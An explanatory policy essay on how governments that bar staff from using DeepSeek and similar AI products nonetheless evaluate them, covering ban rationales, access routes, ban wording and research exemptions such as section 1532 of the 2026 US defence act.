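# Testing AI models that a government has banned its own staff from using

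## Background: why governments ban AI products and why they test them

A staff ban forbids government employees, and sometimes contractors, from using a named AI product on official devices, on official systems or for official work. The most widespread bans concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released R1, a model it claimed could match OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Within weeks, governments in Asia, Australia and North America had told their staff not to use DeepSeek. Some of those governments also run safety institutes, public bodies that measure the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, which they can hardly do without running the models.

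The US Department of Commerce has both banned and tested DeepSeek's products. In March 2025, Reuters reported that bureaus of the department had in recent weeks barred DeepSeek from government-furnished equipment (Freifeld, 2025, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*). One mass email to staff included the instruction "Do not download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek." On 30 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published test results for three DeepSeek models and judged that they lagged behind American ones (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Freifeld didn't name the bureaus, so it is unclear whether NIST's staff received the email.

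### What safety institutes do, and how they reach a model

CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither body licenses models. According to NIST, developers voluntarily bring their most capable systems to CAISI before release. UK AISI says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

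An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how safely it behaves or how well it resists misuse. In the simplest kind, testers count how many problems the model solves from a fixed set, called a benchmark. techUK (2024), a trade association, described three more elaborate techniques that the British institute planned to use. In red teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much a model would help a bad actor cause real harm; the institute has novices or computer science undergraduates attempt potentially harmful tasks with AI. Agent evaluations let the model work semi-autonomously with tools such as external databases. All of these methods require sustained use of the model, and red teamers deliberately try to provoke the behaviour that worries the officials who write bans.

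The risk of that contact depends on how the tester reaches the model. The DeepSeek app and website send whatever the user types to the company's servers. In the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), computer scientist Suranga Seneviratne pointed out that an app also sits on the user's device, where it may have access to other data such as the clipboard. A tester who uses an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to a model running on someone else's machines, doesn't need the app, but the requests still go to whoever operates the model.

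DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download their numerical parameters and run them. Testers who run a model on their own computers (self-hosting) send nothing to DeepSeek and don't need its cooperation. CAISI was still testing the company's models in April 2026, when it evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST. A closed model runs only where its developer permits, so CAISI has to negotiate for the developer's cooperation. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes three such agreements.

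Seneviratne noted that a complete ban is hard to enforce because anyone can host a copy of DeepSeek's models. It is also hard to define. In the Australian state of Victoria, the government's *Administrative Guideline* bans the company's services but not open-source language models that run locally on a government system with appropriate mitigations.

### Why governments ban AI products

Officials complained most about where user data go. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it would keep the data on servers in China. NASA's chief AI officer told staff that the company's servers "operate outside of the United States, raising national security and privacy concerns", according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025). *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of the worldwide response, reports that South Korea's intelligence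 service also said DeepSeek collected users' keyboard-typing patterns, which can identify a person, and could transmit chat records to servers owned by other Chinese companies. The same objection can apply to countries other than China. Kai Riemer, a professor of information technology at the University of Sydney, thought that government data should stay on secure Australian systems regardless of which foreign country was involved. India's finance ministry took a similar view on 29 January 2025, when it told officials to avoid AI tools on office devices and named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

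Storing data abroad is a greater concern if the host state can demand it. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reported that Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, told agencies to manage the exposure of DeepSeek's data to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government. Oregon's state administrators likewise objected that Chinese authorities could obtain the data under Chinese law. This argument rests on legal power and would hold even if Beijing had never made such a demand. Representative Josh Gottheimer went further, claiming there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was already using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data.

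Governments also worry about software security. In his executive order banning DeepSeek from Virginia's state devices, Governor Glenn Youngkin cited research on the app's code. The researchers found that the app could transmit login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States, and that it disabled encryption on certain Apple devices. The chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives warned staff that attackers were already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software.

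Another reason for bans is slanted output. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, gave censorship as one of her reasons. In 2023 the Chinese government directed domestic developers to keep their models to "core socialist values", The Washington Times (2025) reported in an article on tests by Promptfoo, a company that probes AI software for weaknesses. Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek, and the model refused 85 percent of those on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. Promptfoo chose the subjects because they were sensitive, so the figure doesn't show how the model handles routine office tasks. One difference from the data problem matters for testing. Any slant that training produced is in the downloaded weights, so self-hosting does not remove it.

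Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, raised dependence on a supplier half a year after the email to his department's staff. When CAISI published its results, he said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His remark is more an argument against adopting Chinese models anywhere in the economy than a reason for his department's ban.

A government can also ban a domestic supplier's products after a dispute, as the US government did in 2026 when it ordered its agencies to stop using products from the AI developer Anthropic.

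### Why governments test the same products

Rival states and companies keep building with a product after a government bans its own staff from using it, so officials still want to know how good it is. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. It also requires the centre to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security vulnerabilities or malign foreign influence from adversaries' products. No one could do this work while following the Commerce email exactly.

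The public also keeps using the product. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, as the first agencies were blocking it, according to *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a post by Covington lawyers on Inside Global Tech. Christakis and Raj report that worldwide downloads grew 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. A staff ban does not cover private companies, and published test results may be the only help a government can give them in choosing a model. CAISI addressed its warnings about DeepSeek to application developers and consumers as well as to those responsible for national security.

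Testing also helps with defence. Developers use UK AISI's findings to strengthen their models' safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre works with the institute on cyber threats, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Foreign models matter to these testers, as domestic ones do, because attackers can download open weights regardless of what civil servants may install.

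Finally, a test can show whether a ban was a good idea. The AI Security Institute says its evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". The US Navy banned DeepSeek's models on 24 January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its evaluation of them. Banning first is easier to justify than it may seem, because the main reason for the bans was the location of the data, and no benchmark can reveal where a company keeps its users' prompts or which laws bind it. Testing a model can show its slant and how easily an attacker can manipulate it, but the app's code needs a separate inspection. A government could find the weights harmless and still have good reason to block the app.

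### The first wave of DeepSeek bans, January to March 2025

Italy's measure against DeepSeek, which press accounts often list first, covered all Italian users and was not a staff ban. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data after they told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release announcing the order, is dated 30 January. Lim (2025), in *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*, dated the order to 28 January, but that was the day the authority sent its questions.

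On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced a ban on government staff using DeepSeek (Taipei Times, 2025). The Taiwanese government has restricted products that endanger national cybersecurity since 2019, and the ministry classified DeepSeek as one. The restriction also covers public schools, state-owned enterprises and providers of critical infrastructure, according to the ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*.

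Australia followed on 4 February, according to *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the Department of Home Affairs' official list of such orders, although Christakis and Raj give 25 February. The PSPF, or Protective Security Policy Framework, is the security rulebook for federal bodies. Foster's direction requires agencies to keep DeepSeek's apps, web services and other products off every government system and device, and to remove any they find. It covers even bodies with little connection to espionage, such as the Bureau of Meteorology, as HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* noted. Her department had issued the same kind of direction against TikTok in 2023, and issued another against the Russian security firm Kaspersky later in February 2025.

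South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek separately, without a single government-wide order. On 4 February the government sent ministries a notice urging caution with generative AI, including ChatGPT, and by the next day the industry ministry had temporarily blocked DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (2025). By 6 February the police and several other ministries had blocked it too. The defence ministry's block covered only internet-connected computers for military work, according to Gulf Today's *South Korea ministries, police block DeepSeek access on security concerns* (2025). Later that month the privacy regulator halted new downloads of the app for everyone, though the website stayed reachable, according to Nover's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. Like the Italian order, this was a data protection measure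 aimed at the company, and the regulator let the service resume within ten weeks.

In the United States, each agency and state acted on its own. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* gives several of the federal dates.

| Date (2025) | Body | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Told service members not to use the models "in any capacity", for work or personally | Inside Global Tech |
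| 28 January | Pentagon | Began blocking DeepSeek on its networks | Inside Global Tech |
| 28 January | Department of Agriculture | Blocked access through a Microsoft security service | FedScoop |
| 30 January | Department of Transportation | Blocked the application, with some trouble in catching every web address | FedScoop |
| About 30 January | House of Representatives | Barred staff from installing it on House devices or using it for official work | Inside Global Tech |
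| 31 January | NASA | Barred its use with agency data or on government devices and networks | Inside Global Tech |
| 31 January | Texas | Barred AI apps affiliated with China from state-issued devices | Inside Global Tech |
| 10 February | New York | Barred the app from state-managed devices and networks | Inside Global Tech |
| 11 February | Virginia | Barred it for employees, for contractors on state equipment and for anyone on state wireless networks | Inside Global Tech |
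| 12 February | Oregon | Ordered an immediate block on state resources | Christakis and Raj |
| About 6 March | Tennessee and Arkansas | Announced state bans | Christakis and Raj |
| March | Department of Energy | Barred it from department equipment and from personal devices that connect to department networks | FedScoop |
| By March | Commerce bureaus | Barred it from government-furnished equipment | Freifeld |

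Bloomberg's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek's Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) reports, citing a defence official, that Pentagon employees connected work computers to Chinese servers to use the chatbot for at least two days before the block. The Treasury issued no ban because its existing supply chain controls would have kept DeepSeek out anyway, a former Treasury official told FedScoop. Gottheimer and Representative Darin LaHood introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) on 7 February to replace the agencies' separate policies with one federal rule. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026.

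Few of these rules were written with evaluators in mind, though the Energy Department's chief information officer allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories. The lines Freifeld quoted from the Commerce email include no such exception, although the phrase "broadly prohibited" may have left some room. Read literally, the email would have stopped a CAISI employee from opening the web page where DeepSeek's weights can be downloaded. Does running a model to measure it count as using it? If so, who can give permission, and what delays the work in the meantime? What do other governments, companies and the public infer when a government bans its own staff from using a product and then publishes a study of it?

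## What a staff ban forbids, and whether testing counts as use

A ban on DeepSeek can cover up to six things: the company's app, its website, its API, the weights of its models, copies of those weights that other companies run on their own machines, and models that people have made from the weights. A ban on the app alone barely affects a safety institute that can run the weights itself, but a ban on everything DeepSeek has developed can stop the institute's testing altogether.

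### The six forms of access and the dangers of each

The app carries the most risk because it runs on the user's own device. According to the *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) from NÚKIB, the Czech Republic's cyber security agency, the iPhone version used an outdated encryption method and had the keys written into its code. Flaws in the Android version let attackers alter the installation file without invalidating its digital signature, or show fake login screens. These faults endanger the phone whatever the user types, so asking only harmless questions doesn't protect a tester from them.

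The website needs no installation, but prompts still go to servers in China. Days after R1's launch, security analysts found an unprotected database behind the website. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

A program that calls DeepSeek's API sends its prompts to the same servers, and the person using the program may not know this. NÚKIB included the API in its warning partly for this reason. The agency thought that Western companies with no link to China would very likely build DeepSeek's service into their products, especially if the price was low, and that some of their customers' data would then reach DeepSeek.

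Self-hosting keeps the prompts on the tester's machine, but it protects data fully only if the tester also cuts the machine off from DeepSeek's servers. CSIRT-MU, the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, warned in its *Warning* that even a local model can send requests over the web unless someone blocks its outside connections. The weights are numbers in a file and can't open a connection by themselves, but the program that runs them can. In agent evaluations, testers also deliberately give the model tools, which may include web access.

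Some dangers remain even then, starting with the slant in the model's answers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), notes that various investigations found the censorship fairly easy to remove. That helps a company that wants to use the model, but not a tester who wants to measure it as released. Any security holes in code the model writes will be there wherever the model ran, though they do little harm until somebody uses the code. The download itself may also be unsafe. Some older file formats for weights can hold instructions that a computer executes on opening the file, and some models come with scripts that the loading software runs. Newer formats that store only numbers avoid the first problem. *Beyond DeepSeek* reports no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems, but this is only mildly reassuring because nobody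 can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

A tester who lacks the hardware can pay another company to run the weights, but the prompts then go to that company. Meinhardt and colleagues consider the data risk "significantly mitigated" if the host is trustworthy, and much the same as before if the host is a Chinese cloud provider. Testers also may not know exactly what the host is running. It may have compressed the model to save money or added a filter, and the results would then apply to the host's version.

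Finally, anyone may retrain the weights and publish the result as a new model, called a derivative. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, were based on Chinese models. Running a derivative sends no data to the original developer, but the derivative may keep the original's slant.

### Devices, networks, data, people and contracts

Two bans on the same product can affect testers differently, depending on what each ban applies to. The Commerce Department's email applied to government-furnished equipment. Such a rule doesn't cover a researcher's private computer, but it does cover the machines a government laboratory works on. A network block stops a tester from reaching the API and may stop them from downloading the weights, but it doesn't stop them from using weights already on a disk.

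Other rules restrict what data staff may share. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) requires agencies to tell staff not to post any government information into DeepSeek's applications or web services. Sending questions from a public benchmark would not break that instruction, but sending an institute's unpublished questions about weapons might. The same ruling tells staff not to use DeepSeek for any government work. This second instruction restricts testers much more, because it applies to their work on any machine. The Czech government's resolution of July 2025, as NÚKIB (2025) summarised it, tells ministries and the bodies under them not to use DeepSeek's products for their duties, and it also applies to any state-owned device.

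A ban can also bind companies through their contracts. The US *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, forbids defence contractors to use DeepSeek's AI in performing a contract with the Department of Defense. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has proposed a clause for contracts in which a language model will process government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause's requirements would pass down to developers, operators and service providers who may have no contract with the government.

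### The University of British Columbia's rule

The University of British Columbia (UBC), a public university in Canada, distinguished DeepSeek's apps from its model unusually clearly. In March 2025, after a review of government guidelines and security research, UBC (2025) concluded that the mobile, desktop and web applications presented a high degree of privacy and security risk, but that the model, if downloaded from a reputable source, was "not currently known to be high risk". UBC barred the applications from any device, including personal ones, that people use for university business or to log in to a university system, and blocked them on the campus network. It did not restrict the model, and listed it among the alternatives for people who needed an AI tool.

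UBC's formal standard, *U12, Restricted Software and Services* (2025), lists restricted software in a table. A note beside the DeepSeek entry exempts "downloading and making use of the DeepSeek model" from the restriction. In the Kaspersky entry, UBC similarly recommends against the Russian firm's applications but still allows people to read its research.

This position is coherent, given UBC's reasons. UBC objected to the app's collection of personal information and its weak encryption, and neither problem comes with the weights. It did not cite slanted output. Anyone at UBC can therefore download the model and run a benchmark on it without asking, but somebody who wants to study the app, for instance to find out what it transmits, must request a variance from the chief information officer. The rule helps people who test models because they happen to need the part of DeepSeek that UBC considered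 harmless, so it is not really an exemption for testing. Charles University in Prague went further. Its *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* exempts local models as well as security testing, research and analysis of the banned products, so a researcher there may install the app to study it.

The Commerce email is at the other extreme. It told staff not to open websites "related to DeepSeek", which could cover the weights, copies on other companies' servers, every derivative, and even the page where NIST later published its evaluation of DeepSeek. Presumably nobody intended that. The email was a quick instruction to keep staff away from a chatbot, and whoever wrote it may not have thought about weights at all. But an employee who wants to test a model can't tell from the email what it forbids.

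Many bans fall between these two and refer to DeepSeek's "products", a word that may or may not include model weights. HR Career reported that Australia's federal ban covered the app and not the underlying model. But the Australian Government's *Direction 001-2025 on DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) is broader as worded, since an open model is arguably a product too. South Australia, like Victoria, settled the question for its own agencies with a definition that excludes open models run locally on a government system.

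These definitions apply only if a model's entire codebase is open to inspection, and NÚKIB has a similar condition about source code. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and some code. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many think true open source also requires the training data and training code, which developers rarely share. NÚKIB clearly meant to exempt DeepSeek's open models, because it refers to them explicitly, but a strict official could still say that none of them qualifies.

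### Is testing a kind of use?

There is a simple argument that testing a banned model doesn't count as using it. Governments ban an AI product so that their staff won't rely on its answers or give government data to its developer. A tester who asks a model for help with a cyberattack doesn't intend to act on the answer, and need not give the model any government files. On this view, the tester does neither of the things the ban is meant to prevent, so "use" should mean ordinary office use, such as drafting letters or writing code.

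There is good evidence that bans aim to prevent data exposure, but weaker evidence that they aim to prevent reliance on a model's answers. Data exposure was UBC's main reason, and NÚKIB mentioned slanted output only as something "beyond the justification for this warning". NÚKIB also exempts local models for every purpose, including routine office work, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to stop people from trusting DeepSeek's answers. Section 1532, by contrast, covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, even weights that send no data to anyone, so it can't be aimed only at data exposure. Anton van den Hengel, a professor at the University of Adelaide, told HR Career that Australia banned the app "because it comes from China, not because of anything particular that it does". If he is right, the purpose is to keep out products from certain countries, and a tester who installs one defeats that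 purpose as much as a clerk does.

Testers expose no data when they host the model's weights themselves, but they often do when they use the API. An institute's test questions are data too, and those on national security can be more sensitive than most office correspondence. Sending them to the developer would reveal which dangers worry the government. The developer could also train its next model on the questions, after which the test would no longer measure much.

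A more basic difficulty is that most bans are lists of forbidden acts. The verbs in the Commerce email are "download", "view" and "access", and a tester does all three, whatever the purpose. Where American legislators considered testing, they treated it as needing permission. Section 1532 lets the Secretary of Defense waive the ban for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". A House bill in the U.S. Congress would let agency heads approve exceptions if "using" a listed foreign AI is necessary for evaluation or testing. These provisions would be largely pointless if testing were not already a kind of use. The Czech wording is more favourable to the argument that testing isn't use, because it places testing outside the warning's scope and the tester needs nobody's approval, although NÚKIB still thought it necessary to state this explicitly.

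Testing the app also puts the same faulty code on a phone as ordinary use does, and an attacker can exploit it regardless of why it was installed. Using a spare phone with no official data on it would reduce the harm, but a security officer will reasonably want to check that precaution before agreeing. This objection to testing is weaker for self-hosted weights, since the program that runs them usually comes from someone other than DeepSeek and the tester can isolate the whole machine.

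The argument is therefore a good reason to write a testing exemption into a ban, especially for self-hosted weights, but a weak basis for assuming that a ban without one allows testing. An employee who relied on it without asking first would risk the security office disagreeing later.

### Five hard cases

The table applies four kinds of wording to five situations that a safety institute might face. Each cell shows whether the tester may go ahead.

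| Situation | Apps and web access barred, model permitted (UBC) | Services and API covered, local open models and testing exempt (NÚKIB) | Any AI "developed by" the company (section 1532) | Anything "related to" the company (Commerce email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a rented cloud server | Yes | Yes for testing; unclear for other work | Probably only with a waiver | No, if staff reach it from official equipment |
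| Developer's API called from an official laptop | Unclear | Yes for testing | Only with a waiver | No |
| Contractor testing for the agency | Yes for weights | Yes | Only with a waiver | Unclear on the contractor's own machines |
| Self-hosted banned model grading another model | Yes | Yes | Only with a waiver | No |
| Domestic product built on banned weights | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No, if read literally |

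**Weights on a rented cloud server.** DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an office computer, so an agency without specialised hardware may have to rent it. The exclusion in the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* requires the model to be "deployed locally on a government system". A rented server is in a private company's building, but the agency controls what runs on it. No data reaches DeepSeek whether the server is rented or owned, so the sensible reading of "locally" is "under the agency's control". The text doesn't settle this, however, and a cautious security office could insist on government-owned hardware.

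A tester may want to call the developer's API from an official laptop even when the weights are available, because the developer's service can include filters that the download lacks. UBC's standard lists web, mobile and desktop applications but doesn't mention the API. A short script that calls the API is not obviously any of these, but UBC's concerns about data still fully apply, and a prudent researcher would request a variance. In the Czech Republic, whether such testing is allowed may depend on the tester's employer. NÚKIB's warning covers operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems, and it exempts testing. The government's resolution binds ministries, and NÚKIB's summary of it mentions an exemption for local models but none for testing. A ministry employee may therefore have less freedom to test the API than an engineer at a power company.

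**A contractor testing for the agency.** Under a rule about official equipment, an agency may be able to hire an outside laboratory to test a banned model, provided that the laboratory uses its own machines and gives the agency only a report. Victoria's guideline covers contractors, consultants and vendors, but only those with access to government networks, data or devices. Section 1532 rules out this arrangement for the Defense Department because it bans contractors from using the model to perform the contract, whoever owns the computer. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that defence suppliers will have to certify compliance and could face liability under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, if their certification is wrong. A laboratory in that position would want to see the waiver before downloading the model.

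Evaluations can produce thousands of written answers, and testers often have a second model grade them because people are too slow. They may want to use a banned open-weight model as the grader because it is cheap and doesn't change between tests. The argument that testing is not use fails here, because the testers rely on the banned model's judgement. Its slant could distort the results, for instance if it marked an accurate answer about Taiwan as wrong. The Czech rule allows a local model for any purpose, including grading. If the testers reached the grader through DeepSeek's API, they would need the exemption for testing, which covers only analysis "of the Affected Products", meaning DeepSeek's own. But the waiver in section 1532 refers to evaluation needed for national security without specifying what is being evaluated, so the Secretary could probably approve a DeepSeek grader for a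 test of an American model.

If an American company retrains R1 and sells the result to an agency under its own name, it is unclear whether the company or DeepSeek counts as the developer. Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's AI and any "successor artificial intelligence" without defining the phrase, and Freshfields thinks it raises "potentially complex questions" of interpretation. The most natural reading is that a successor is DeepSeek's own next model, which would leave out the American product. But most of the product's weights may still be DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also made some smaller models by training Meta's Llama to imitate R1, so a ban on what DeepSeek developed seems to cover models that began as American ones.

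Other wordings give different answers. A U.S. Senate bill covers AI "provided by" a listed foreign entity, which on its face would exempt a product that an American company provides. Victoria's definition includes products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which a strict reader could apply to the weights inside someone else's product. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have removed the doubt. It defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited foreign AI, including any foreign components, in the performance of GSA contracts, according to *AI for GSA Contractors*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Industry objected to the ban on foreign components, among other things, and GSA published a revised clause on 17 June 2026 (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026,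 *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*).

Staff can follow a rule about components only if they know what the components are. A vendor might not tell its customers which weights it started from, and a safety institute could find out only by testing the product.

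## Exemptions for research and testing: how they are written and who grants them

An exemption lets staff use a banned product for a stated purpose. Governments have mostly chosen among three designs. A standing exception lets staff use the product for a named purpose, such as security research, sometimes after they record their precautions. NÚKIB's exclusion for testing is a standing exception. A case-by-case waiver requires a named official to approve each use. In the third design, the head of the agency that wants to use the product can approve an exception and notify outside overseers, who can complain but have no veto. Some bans have no exemption. The lines that Freifeld quoted from the Commerce Department's email don't contain one.

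The choice matters mostly because it determines who can grant an exemption. The head of an agency that runs tests usually wants the results, while a security official in another department is responsible for keeping the product out and gains little by granting an exemption.

### TikTok and the Texas researchers

Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in December 2022. The act gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 60 days to write standards for removing TikTok from federal agencies' information technology. Those standards had to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and "security researchers". Agencies that relied on an exception had to document how they would reduce the risk.

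OMB memorandum M-23-13, issued in February 2023, gave agencies 30 days to remove TikTok and set up an internal process for deciding on exceptions. It ruled out blanket exceptions for a whole agency. A federal security researcher therefore still needed approval from someone at their own agency.

An exception for security researchers is narrower than one for research. It plainly covers an engineer who takes the app apart to see what it transmits, but much less clearly a psychologist who studies the app's effect on teenagers. If a government copied the phrase into a ban on an AI model, staff could probably test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, but a study of its political slant would be harder to defend as security research.

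In December 2022, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to ban TikTok from their devices. Public universities complied, and some also blocked the app on their campus networks. The legislature put the ban into law in 2023, with exceptions for law enforcement and for developing or implementing information security measures, but not for academic research.

In July 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study the effects of technology on society, sued Abbott and other officials. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University represented the coalition. The coalition told the court that the ban had forced one member, Jacqueline Vickery of the University of North Texas, who studies how young people use social media, to suspend research projects and change her teaching. It also argued that the ban was preventing academics from studying the dangers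 Texas had cited to justify it.

The coalition lost in December 2023, when Judge Robert Pitman upheld the ban as a reasonable, viewpoint-neutral restriction on the state's devices and networks. He pointed out that professors could still use TikTok on personal devices not used for state business.

One district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but his reasoning would apply easily to AI. A government that owns the computers has wide freedom to decide what runs on them, so researchers who want an exemption will probably have to get it from whoever writes the ban. The alternative Pitman pointed to, studying TikTok on a private phone, is also less useful to people who test AI models, because hardly anyone owns a computer that can run a model the size of R1. Texas has since barred Chinese AI apps from state-issued devices too, so Vickery's colleagues could face the same obstacle if they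 want to study DeepSeek's app.

### Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Section 1532, which AGORA reproduces, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices.

"Covered artificial intelligence" means AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. The definition also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake, directly or indirectly. A start-up that High Flyer has funded could therefore fall under the ban even if it has no other connection to DeepSeek.

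Section 1532 has a second, much wider term, "covered artificial intelligence company". It includes any provider of AI models or applications that is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries. It also includes any provider on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted foreign parties, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the section 1260H list.

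For Chinese companies other than DeepSeek, Congress told the Secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude products he determines to be a risk to national security. Contractors likewise had to stop using DeepSeek's AI on defence work within the 30 days, but they need to stop using another Chinese company's model only if the Secretary issues guidance against it. The contractor ban covers only work on the defence contract, so a university laboratory with Pentagon money may go on studying DeepSeek with other funds.

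Several published summaries omit this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition on systems from DeepSeek, High Flyer and the covered nations generally. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's client alert, says much the same, and Freshfields merges the two definitions into one. A defence tester who relied on any of these would think that every Chinese model needs a waiver.

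In June 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to the section 1260H list, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Both groups have parent companies in the Cayman Islands and might have argued that they were not domiciled in China, but the listing covers them regardless of domicile. Defence staff can still use a covered company's models until the Secretary issues guidance against them.

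The same goes for Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is part of the Consolidated Screening List. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted that NIST had called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. Unless such guidance exists, a Pentagon team can test that model under section 1532 without asking anyone's permission, but needs a waiver to test even the smallest and oldest DeepSeek model.

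The Secretary can grant a waiver on any of four grounds. One is "scientifically valid research", which seems to suit an evaluation. Congress took the definition of that term from the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, whose research standards refer to knowledge relevant to education. The drafters presumably wanted a ready-made definition of sound research, but a strict lawyer could object that measuring a model's skill at hacking has nothing to do with education.

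A better ground for testers is "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". It is unclear whether "needed for national security" limits all four activities or only "other analysis", though the more natural reading is that it limits all four. Tests of whether a model can help build weapons or break into networks would then qualify easily, while a comparison of its performance on office tasks would be harder to justify. Of the other two grounds, one covers counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities, and the other covers mission-critical functions. Both suit operational use of DeepSeek better than testing.

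Whatever the ground for a waiver, the Secretary must determine that it is necessary and must decide case by case. Congress did not define "case", which could mean one prompt session, one model or a year's programme of evaluations. A Secretary who wanted quick results could read the term broadly. He need not decide personally, because general defence law lets him act through officials he designates.

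The Secretary must also take the steps he "considers necessary" to mitigate the risks of a waiver. He could require an isolated machine with no internet connection, or decide that a particular test needs no precautions. Section 1534 of the same act requires the department to develop AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments for experiments, which would be a natural place to run a banned model. Section 1532 sets no expiry date for waivers and no form for requesting them. It also doesn't require the department to report waivers to Congress, so outsiders may never learn that one has been granted.

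Section 6604 covers intelligence agencies separately. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), it instructs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines that require the removal of DeepSeek, or its successors, from intelligence systems and related ones. Neither CRS nor WilmerHale mentions a waiver in summarizing this section, though both describe the waivers in section 1532. Any exception for testing would presumably appear in the Director's guidelines, as the exceptions to the TikTok ban did in OMB's guidance. Such an exception would be useful to the agencies, since measuring a rival's technology is ordinary intelligence work.

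### The 2026 orders against DeepSeek

Section 1532 doesn't bind CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, but a later order applies to civilian agencies. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, directed these agencies to stop acquiring DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) didn't publish the notice until 20 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

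Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains the procedure. An interagency council investigates a supplier and recommends excluding it. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each may adopt, change or reject the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

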